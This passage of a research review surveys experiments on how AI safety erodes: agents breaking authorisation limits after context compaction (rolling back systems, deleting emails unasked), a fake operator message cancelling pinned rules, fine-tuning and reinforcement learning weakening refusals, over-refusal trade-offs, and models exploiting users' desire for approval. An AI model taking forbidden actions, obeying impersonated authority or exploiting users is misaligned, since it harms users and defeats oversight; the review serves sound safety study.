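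Chen found a much larger effect, but in those sessions the user directly asked for the forbidden action after the compaction. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested how much such opportunities to break a rule matter. Their agents did ordinary jobs in simulated workplaces. One had to prepare to roll a faulty production system back to an earlier version, but needed the release owner's approval before making the change. The researchers varied whether the agent's context still contained the limits on its authority and whether the software let it take the forbidden step. The approved way of doing the job was always available. The table covers 1,200 runs with five models.

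| Limits in the context | Forbidden step possible | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The zeros follow from the design, because an agent can't take a step that the software doesn't offer. The useful comparison is between 9% and 55%. In ten more workplaces, each with a forbidden step available and pressure to finish, the rate was 62% without the limits and 0% with them.

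Ying and colleagues then tested the effect of compaction separately from the effect of omitting rules. In four of these workplaces, they did 100 runs of each condition. Agents broke the limits in 0% of runs with the full history, 0% with a summary that kept the limits and 87% with a summary that left them out. This shows that agents can work safely from a summary if it includes the rules. The 87% is not typical, because these were the four workplaces with the highest violation rates. The researchers also removed the limits deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real summaries omit rules.

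Ying and colleagues' conclusion that compaction is not harmful in itself may hold for authorisation limits, but summaries can disrupt an agent's work in other ways. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated apps in which an agent could look up lost information again. At 590 points where compaction occurred, they restarted the agent from the same state, either with the recent history intact or with an updated summary in its place. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or produced an error about 11 percentage points more often. From the second action onwards, it also repeated more of its earlier steps. These were ordinary mistakes, but an agent that loses track of what it has done could, for example, send the same payment twice without breaking any stated rule.

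### Putting the rules back

Most of these violations occur because the summary omits a rule, so the obvious remedy is to add the rules back after every compaction. Chen tested this method, called "constraint pinning". The software copies the rules into a protected list, inserts them word for word after each summary and checks that they are still there. The violation rate fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Fifty rules of that length would need only about 2,400 tokens.

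Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. Chen gave three models requests that resembled the forbidden ones but were allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. With pinning, the models completed 99% of these, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule was listed with 15 irrelevant ones.

Adding a rule back can work better than never compacting. Wang and colleagues tested six of their rules on an agent that was free to use tools. The agent complied 73% of the time when it had the full 100,000-token history, with the rule near the beginning. Compliance fell to 32% after compaction, about the same as with no rule, but rose to 99.7% when the researchers put the rule after the summary. This is probably because the rule then came immediately before the request. Even a rule that stays in the context can lose force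 over a long conversation, so the benefit of pinning may shrink as the context fills up again. Gamage suggests resetting the context before prohibitions lose force, which would help only if the prohibitions carried over into the new context.

Someone or something also has to identify the rules to pin, and pinning can't protect a limit that nobody has stated. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list. It caught 93% of the rules on average, and compliance after compaction rose from about 54% to 95%. It did worst on rules about what the agent may do, missing about 12% of them, and breaking these rules is likely to do the most harm. The method also has no step for deleting a rule, so if a user later lifts a restriction, the list may contain contradictory instructions.

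Restating a rule is also less effective if the summary contradicts it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from a large inbox, but not to act until told. They compacted 20 sessions and continued each one five times, with messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. In 28 of these, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. When the researchers repeated that instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn. At least one summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which conflicted with the restored instruction.

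Pinned rules also depend on the model correctly identifying who has the authority to change them. When Chen inserted a message that posed as the operator and cancelled the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced the rate only to 10%. Chen argues that genuine rule changes need to reach the agent through a separate channel that ordinary text can't imitate.

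Checking the summary before the agent starts using it can reduce the remaining risk. In *Slipstream*, the agent keeps working from its full history while another process writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed for the steps it took in the meantime. This raised task accuracy by up to 8.8 points. But the check covers only two to four steps on average, so it could easily fail to notice that the summary left out a rule that won't matter for another hundred actions.

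Shen and colleagues instead check the agent's actions. After restoring the relevant rules, their software compares each proposed action with them before carrying it out. If an action would break a rule, the software first completes the missing step, such as getting approval, or blocks the action. With GPT-5.5, this reduced unsafe completions to zero in their tests. The tests separated rules from tasks with long histories rather than compaction. The check can enforce only the rules that the software recorded.

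## Experiments on fine-tuning after safety training

Restoring a missing rule helps only if the model's weights still lead it to follow rules and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken both behaviours. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small number of harmful examples removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even harmless data weakened refusals, although by less, so this can happen by accident. Later experiments have found effects ranging from almost no change to the loss of most refusals.

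### Why harmless data weakens refusals

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. A model that starts with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse, so further training can undo the refusal just by making a different opening more likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed this in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025).

An experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000, until neither complied with any request in a harmful test set. They then fine-tuned both on 100 harmless instructions, which raised the attack success rate to 85.7% in the first copy and 59.6% in the second. When they made every answer begin with a refusal phrase, without changing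 the weights, the rates fell to 34.9% and 2.1%. The second copy could therefore still complete a refusal almost every time, but often no longer began one on its own.

Another explanation is that models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites evidence for this from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), which also found that the tendency is stronger in larger models. Reversion can't be the whole explanation, because more training doesn't always reduce refusals. In one sequence of fine-tuning tasks in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026), the third task lowered a model's attack success rate from 72.9% to 57.9%.

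A third explanation is that the task data overlaps with harmful data. Some harmless examples push the weights in a similar direction to harmful ones, and He, Xia and Henderson showed in *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) that training on such examples damages safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues instead trained on the 100 harmless examples predicted to conflict least with safety. The standard version of Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%, and in one of the three versions of the model, the examples it selected did more damage than random ones. Overlap makes the erosion worse but isn't necessary for it. This is consistent with Springer and colleagues' fourth-power argument, which describes training that starts out harmless and later turns towards the sensitive weights.

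Guo, Chen and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They call this explanation safety routing. To test it, they estimated which word the model would produce if it stopped after each layer. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but words that begin a compliant answer gained strength earlier and ended up stronger.

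The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. This suggests the model could still recognise harmful requests, since relearning that ability would probably have taken many more examples.

The evidence that the fault lies in the last layers is weaker. Guo, Chen and colleagues copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. But a model computes its next word almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore the refusal even if the fault had arisen in an earlier layer.

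In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that harmless data pose the greatest risk to safety when they train a model to answer harmless requests that it previously tended to refuse. The model can then become less likely to refuse harmful requests too. This happened only when the change in behaviour was large and the model couldn't achieve it by learning a narrow habit specific to the training examples.

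A judge model rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On one set of requests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after training on harmless requests it had tended to refuse, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. A content filter flagged none of the training examples in the second case, so a developer who screened the data for harmful content would not have noticed the danger.

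### How much the training method matters

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of ordinary data. Guo, Chen and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by training it on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions. Wang, Hu and colleagues saw little change after training the same model on a cleaned version of Alpaca. The training method probably explains most of the difference. The table shows results from Guo, Chen and colleagues for the standard version of Llama-3.1-8B, including its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

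| Harmless examples | Attack success, all weights trained | Attack success, LoRA | MMLU, all weights trained | MMLU, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 6.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 100 | 75.4% | 2.4% | 55.0% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | 71.2% | 44.8% | 28.0% | 65.3% |

When the researchers trained only LoRA's small added matrices, 100 examples did no measurable harm. Wang, Hu and colleagues also used LoRA to train this model on 100 ordinary instructions, and its harmfulness score went from 1.01 to 1.00. The studies' results are therefore consistent where their methods are most alike.

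The MMLU scores suggest that training all the weights was unusually destructive in this experiment. After about 25 updates, the model had lost nearly 14 points, and with 5,000 examples it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Guo, Chen and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety, which is fair for 100 examples but not for 5,000. Few developers would release a model in that state, so these figures are weak evidence of how much damage competent fine-tuning does.

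The LoRA results are more relevant to ordinary practice, and they show that the protection fades with more data. With 5,000 examples, LoRA preserved most of Llama's general knowledge but raised its attack success rate to 44.8%. Under the same fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

### Three tasks in every order

A company may fine-tune the same model several times as its needs change. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They used LoRA with 5,000 examples per task and tried all six orders. After each task, they tested the models on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and used a judge model to classify each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the attack success rate before fine-tuning and after each task.

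| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 52.1 → 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 5.8 → 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| Summaries, code, science | 52.1 → 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 5.8 → 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 52.1 → 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 5.8 → 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| Science, code, summaries | 52.1 → 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |
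| Summaries, science, code | 52.1 → 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 5.8 → 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
| Science, summaries, code | 52.1 → 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |

Both models ended every sequence less safe than they began. The average rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. A smaller test with Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern but much less damage, with the average rate rising from 2.1% to 8.5%.

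The last task had a large effect on the final rate. Llama's averaged 48% when science questions came last, 31% when summaries did and 22% when code did. Mistral's averages followed the same order, at 75%, 68% and 63%. The damage a task did also depended on when it came. Science questions raised Llama's rate by less than 5 points when they came first and by 13 or 22 points when they came last.

Finishing with code lowered the rate of harmful answers in all four cases, though the models had not necessarily begun to refuse again. The judge counted any answer without harmful content as safe, so a confused or useless answer would also have lowered the rate.

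The first round of fine-tuning caused most of the damage. Averaged over the six task orders, it raised Mistral's rate by 12 points, the second raised it by 7, and the third lowered it by 2. For Llama, the increases were 17, 7 and 4 points. Testing a model only after the final round would therefore show how much safety it had lost, but could give the wrong idea of which round was responsible.

Safety can erode even when the tasks are the same. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the models on three successive batches of code, with a third as much data in total, the rates still rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

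### Replaying safety examples

The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing earlier safety examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to each task's data. Of these, 350 were refusals of harmful requests, and 150 were helpful answers to harmless requests that looked harmful.

They tried two ways of using these examples, both separately and together. The first trained the model to produce the supplied answers, as in ordinary supervised training. The second trained it to match the scores the original model gave to every possible next token in the same text. The table shows final results averaged over three of the six orders. The researchers measured over-refusal on 500 difficult harmless requests from the OR-Bench benchmark.

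| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replayed safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replaying answers lowered Mistral's attack success rate by 51.1 points compared with the original model, but raised its over-refusal rate by 53.4 points. Matching the original model's outputs lowered attack success by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Replay teaches the model new behaviour from the examples, whereas matching preserves its existing behaviour, including its faults. So after matching, Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three-quarters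 of the difficult harmless ones.

Scores on the three tasks were similar whichever method the researchers used, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice that a model had started refusing two-thirds of these harmless requests. Changing the mix of replayed examples gives some control over these refusals. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral with both methods in two of the orders, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, but attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

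Without replay, fine-tuning also made the models less likely to refuse requests of any kind. Llama's over-refusal rate fell from 72.4% to 11.1% as its attack success rate rose. This fits Wang, Hu and colleagues' idea of a general shift away from refusing. It also means that some of the lost refusals were of harmless requests, which users would want answered.

### The refusal direction as a warning sign

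Developers might be able to monitor safety directly if it has a recognisable form inside a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference in activity defines a direction in the space of possible internal states. Removing that direction from a model's activity almost eliminated its refusals of harmful requests.

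Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far this direction turned during fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. In Mistral, the similarity to the original direction was 0.74 after training on the tasks alone and 0.72 with replayed safe answers, but the first model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the second with 1.0%. With output matching, the similarity was 0.98 and the model complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, so the model whose direction turned least was not the safest.

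The direction can also stop controlling refusals. In the original Llama model, removing it eliminated 69% of refusals on a set of 60 harmful requests. In the model trained with replayed answers, removing that model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6%. Refusal may have come to depend on a different direction or layer, but the researchers couldn't determine which because they examined only one layer in each model.

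### Results from other protective methods

Training a model to match its earlier outputs works much better when the model was safe to begin with. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave LLaMA2-7B safety training with 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on a single harmless task. Attacks then succeeded 66.0% of the time if the task was mathematics, 46.4% if it was code and 6.2% if it was classifying film reviews. When they also trained the model to match its earlier outputs on a few hundred safety examples, all three rates were below 1%. This reduced its mathematics score from 24.8% to 22.0% and had a smaller effect on the other two tasks.

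Restricting changes to the weights was less reliable. Elastic weight consolidation estimates which weights matter most for earlier training and penalises changes to them. With this method, the attack success rate was still 44.8% after the mathematics task. The code score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%, so the penalty also obstructed new learning.

Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in runs where a tenth of the task data was harmful. In those runs, attack success rates were 77% to 87% after ordinary fine-tuning and below 6% with output matching. The models trained with output matching refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

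SafeAnchor, a method by Guo, Wu and Yiu, is designed for models that are fine-tuned in several rounds. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which changes to the LoRA weights would most affect safe answers. In each layer, about eight directions account for most of the effect. The method removes most of the movement in these directions from each training update and penalises changes in the model's answers to the safety examples. After each round, it tests the model and briefly retrains it on safety data if the score has dropped too far.

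Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to five subjects. They measured safety on a scale from 0 to 100 by averaging the model's refusal rate on harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
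| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary LoRA, the safety score fell by 13.1, 16.8 and then 17.9 points over the first three subjects. Later losses were smaller, possibly because there was less safety left to lose. With SafeAnchor, the score fell by about 2 points per subject. Most of the improvement came from removing updates in the sensitive directions, which alone raised the score after three subjects from 43.6 to 82.4. The penalty and the retraining together added less than 3 points. SafeAnchor's final model averaged 61.4 on the subjects themselves, close to the 62.7 from ordinary LoRA.

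These results conflict with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's. In their experiment, the damage slowed after the first task and depended heavily on the order of the tasks, while Guo, Wu and Yiu found that ordinary LoRA's final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders of the first three subjects. Mixing in about 9% safety examples almost eliminated harmful compliance in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, but 10% still left a large loss in Guo, Wu and Yiu's. The studies used different models, tasks and safety examples, which may explain some of the conflict. Guo, Wu and Yiu's use of a combined score may also contribute, because replaying refusals wouldn't necessarily protect a model's truthfulness or prevent bias.

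The SafeAnchor figures are also inconsistent. Guo, Wu and Yiu set the threshold for retraining at 86.8 and report that every retrained model recovered to above it. If so, the average after three subjects could not be 85.2. The threshold may apply to a separate test of refusals, but Guo, Wu and Yiu calculate it from the combined score of 91.4. They also report no over-refusal rates, so it is unclear whether SafeAnchor avoids the main drawback of replay.

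### An agent experiment in which safety persisted

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same erosion in agents but found that most of the safety training survived. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the results of the agent's actions. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky if the agent is careless. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the dose and updated the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

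Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using pairs of attempts at the same task. For safety training, the preferred attempt was the safer one, and for helpfulness training it was the one more likely to have completed the task. Two judge models rated safety and helpfulness on separate scales from 0 to 3. Plaut tested each trained model on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

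To measure how much safety survived, Plaut compared models that had both kinds of training with models that had only one:

Persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) ÷ (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A persistence of 1 means that the later helpfulness training did not reduce the model's safety, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than with helpfulness training alone. For example, the model Phi 4 averaged 2.66 after safety training alone, 1.55 after helpfulness training alone and 2.39 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence was therefore (2.39 − 1.55) ÷ (2.66 − 1.55), or 0.76.

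The average over the four models was 0.84 at both the usual DPO setting and a looser one that let the models change more. Individual values ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. The next table gives average scores at the looser setting, calculated from the results for each model and judge.

| Training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
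| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |

Persistence at this setting also varied with the judge, from about 0.7 with GPT-5 mini to about 1.0 with Qwen 3 32B. Each judge scored models trained on the other's ratings, so the gap could come from the training data as well as the scoring.

### Why Plaut's result differs

Safety in ToolEmu mostly means taking care, not refusing. An agent can be both safe and helpful by checking a patient's records before changing a dose, but it can't both refuse a harmful request and fulfil it. In Plaut's training data, the safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated, so the helpfulness pairs did little to favour careless behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains no refusals, so it may more consistently push a model away from refusing.

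The training method may also have protected the models. DPO discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, which in the second stage was the safety-trained model. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't do this unless developers add a similar restraint, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did when they trained models to match their original outputs. Plaut doubts that the restraint explains the result, because the safety stage used it too and still changed the models a great deal. But a restraint that allows large changes could still have reduced the damage in the second stage. Plaut didn't try supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks, which would have tested this directly.

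Another difference is that the original models were already unsafe on these tasks, as were all 15 of the other open models that Plaut tested. The experiment therefore tested how well the safety training that Plaut had just added survived, not the developers' own. However, both Guo, Chen and colleagues and Alssum and colleagues found that models they had just trained to refuse lost much of that behaviour after fine-tuning on harmless data. Plaut used the same set of tasks in both training stages, so the second stage may have weakened the safety training less than fine-tuning on mathematics or code would have.

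The helpfulness training may also have been too weak to undo much of the safety training. On its own, it barely changed the original models' average helpfulness, which was 2.22 before and 2.21 after. After safety training, it raised helpfulness from 1.48 to 1.62, recovering less than a fifth of what safety training had removed. Safety training had a much larger effect when it came second, removing nearly all the difference that earlier helpfulness training had made. Plaut thinks it unlikely that the helpfulness training was ineffective but hasn't ruled it out. A harder test would use a second stage that restored most of the lost helpfulness, then measure how much of the added safety remained.

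## Experiments on reinforcement learning after safety training

Plaut's models learned from pairs of attempts prepared in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from new attempts it makes throughout training. In short experiments on small open models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has eroded refusals much less than supervised fine-tuning has. But the result depends on what is rewarded, and developers have published little about long training runs.

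### How reinforcement learning reweights answers

In a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model answers the same prompt several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that solves a maths problem in two of eight attempts has an average reward of 0.25. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

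Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model already gives at least occasionally, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push a model towards text it would almost never have written. This may help protect safety behaviour during reinforcement learning, which would fit Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers did little damage.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out how this reweighting affects safety. They assume that a model first picks a path, meaning a general way of answering, and that each path has a fixed chance of succeeding and a fixed chance of being safe. Training changes only how often the model picks each path. It maximises average success minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible result multiplies each path's original probability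 by

w = exp(success/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Average safety after training is therefore E[safety × w]/E[w], where E is an average over the original model's paths. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E[safety × w] = E[safety] × E[w] + Cov(safety, w). Dividing by E[w] and subtracting the original safety gives

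change in safety = Cov(safety, w)/E[w]

Safety falls if the more successful paths tend to be less safe, rises if they tend to be safer, and stays the same if success and safety are unrelated.

For example, suppose a model has two equally likely paths. The first always succeeds and is safe 90% of the time, while the second always fails and is safe 98% of the time. At β = 1, w is about 2.72 for the first path and 1 for the second. The covariance is −0.034 and E[w] is 1.86, so safety falls by about 1.8 percentage points.

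| | How often the model picks the successful path | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 94.0% |
| After training, β = 1 | 73% | 92.2% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 90.0% |

The stronger penalty preserves safety only by limiting how much the model learns. At β = 1, the model still fails the task 27% of the time.

Cho and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit on the change in safety, based on how much the path probabilities change. In this example, the limit at β = 1 is a fall of 46 points, while the actual fall is 1.8 points. At β = 0.1, the limit is a fall of 100 points, which is the largest fall possible.

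A more serious restriction is that the theorem covers only prompts used in training. If these are all maths problems, neither the reward nor the penalty applies to the model's answers to harmful requests. Training can still change those answers, because it updates the weights that produce them, and the formula doesn't limit the size of that change.

### Harmfulness after training on mathematics and code

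Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models with their starting models on 1,418 harmful requests from five test sets. They did the same for two models that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. Harmfulness scores from a second classifier, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.02 after RLVR and rose by 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning.

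Three of the six RLVR models started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which had already been trained as assistants. The table shows their percentages of harmful answers, along with those of the two supervised models.

| Model | BeaverTails (1,000 requests) | Hate speech (178) | Controversial topics (40) | Physical safety (100) | General harmful questions (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 14.0 |
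| + RLVR on code | 14.9 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 28.2 | 14.4 |
| + RLVR on maths | 17.1 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| + RLVR on maths | 15.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| + supervised (OpenThinker) | 27.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| + supervised (s1.1) | 50.3 | 20.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 45.0 |

The average fall in harmful answers after RLVR came entirely from two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model. It gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests before RLVR, and the two trained models did so for 51% and 39%. In the three models trained from Instruct versions, the rate across all 1,418 requests rose by 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 points. These three results are the ones that matter for erosion, because the maths model had little safety behaviour to lose. The choice of requests cannot explain the 32B model's rise on BeaverTails, from 9.9% to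 15.7%, but this result comes from a single training run.

These results support Cho and colleagues' claim that RLVR does less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but they don't show that RLVR does no damage. They may also exaggerate the gap between the methods, because the supervised models learned much more mathematics. On a 30-problem competition exam, the 32B model's score rose from 13.3% to 16.7% after RLVR, a gain of one problem. The supervised models scored 53.3% and 60.0%. A fairer test would compare the methods after equal gains in mathematics.

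The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the small changes in safety either. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the 32B model and 0.0001 for their 7B models. At the lower value, raising a path's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points multiplies its weight by about 22,000. Safety would therefore have almost no influence on the theoretical optimum. The models probably stayed close to their starting points because training was short and ended early.

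### Rewards that conflict with safety

Harmful advice can please a user, although it doesn't help a model solve a maths problem. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings where such advice pleases the user. In the first, the model was a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as substance abuse. In the second, it was a general chatbot advising users who were thinking of trying something harmful for the first time. The third involved political questions.

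The reward was a second language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they preferred answers that validated a harmful plan or matched their politics. Safe answers could also earn high rewards, for example through a warmer tone. A separate judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 10. The main measure was the largest gap during training between a model's scores with gameable users and its scores with other users. The judge's scores correlated at 0.83 with the researchers' ratings of 150 answers.

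Larger models became less harmful than smaller ones in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the harm gap), but more harmful in the advice (+0.81) and political (+0.72) settings.

Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7B base models, which had not been trained as assistants, to test whether size or safety training protected the larger models in the therapy setting. The base models became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as the base models showed little or no harm. This suggests that safety training protected the larger models. The researchers made this comparison for the therapy setting, so the greater harm from larger models elsewhere shows that size can increase harm, but not that safety training does.

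The reversal is partly due to the prompts. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer became more harmful. When they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern was close to that in the therapy setting. They suggest that larger models respond better to clear warnings but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's desire for approval.

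Tests before training were mostly poor predictors of harm afterwards. The 4B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen1.5-Chat all began therapy training with no harm gap, but the 4B version ended with a larger gap than the two smaller models. Of seven safety benchmarks, only one, which measures sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users), strongly predicted harm, and only in the advice setting.

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that safety training protects a model during reinforcement learning by making harmful answers too rare to reinforce. Each of their runs lasted 300 steps and produced about 1,500 answers to gameable users. An answer with a 1-in-1,000 chance would appear once or twice in such a run, but about 1,500 times in a run a thousand times as long. The protection could therefore weaken in longer runs, which the experiment did not test.

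### Safety at different stages of reasoning training

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the safety of OLMo 3 at several stages of training. OLMo 3 is an open 7B model whose developers released a copy after each stage. It has two branches, an ordinary assistant called Instruct and a model called Think that learned to reason at length before answering. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of final answers that a judge model rated unsafe on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

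| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

In three of the four columns, the final model was less safe than the model after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, so reinforcement learning did not necessarily cause the decline in safety.

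The training data and reward also made a large difference. OLMo's developers trained several versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 10.3% after training on instruction-following, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after a general set of tasks, compared with 39.0% in the base model. The versions differed in both data and reward, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

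A reasoning model can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Qwen3 models let users turn extended reasoning on or off. When Latif and colleagues turned it on, the share of unsafe answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6B model, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model and from 16.4% to 18.9% in the 4B model. The 8B model's rise, from 18.3% to 20.0%, could be due to chance. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found a clearer loss in the 8B model on another benchmark, where its safety score for requests involving deception fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Researchers who compare a model before and after reasoning training should therefore test both versions with and without extended reasoning.

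Missing answers can also distort such comparisons. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests. Of the answers it gave, 18.3% were unsafe. The rate falls to 11.7% if missing answers count as safe, but a model that reaches its length limit while reasoning has not refused the request.

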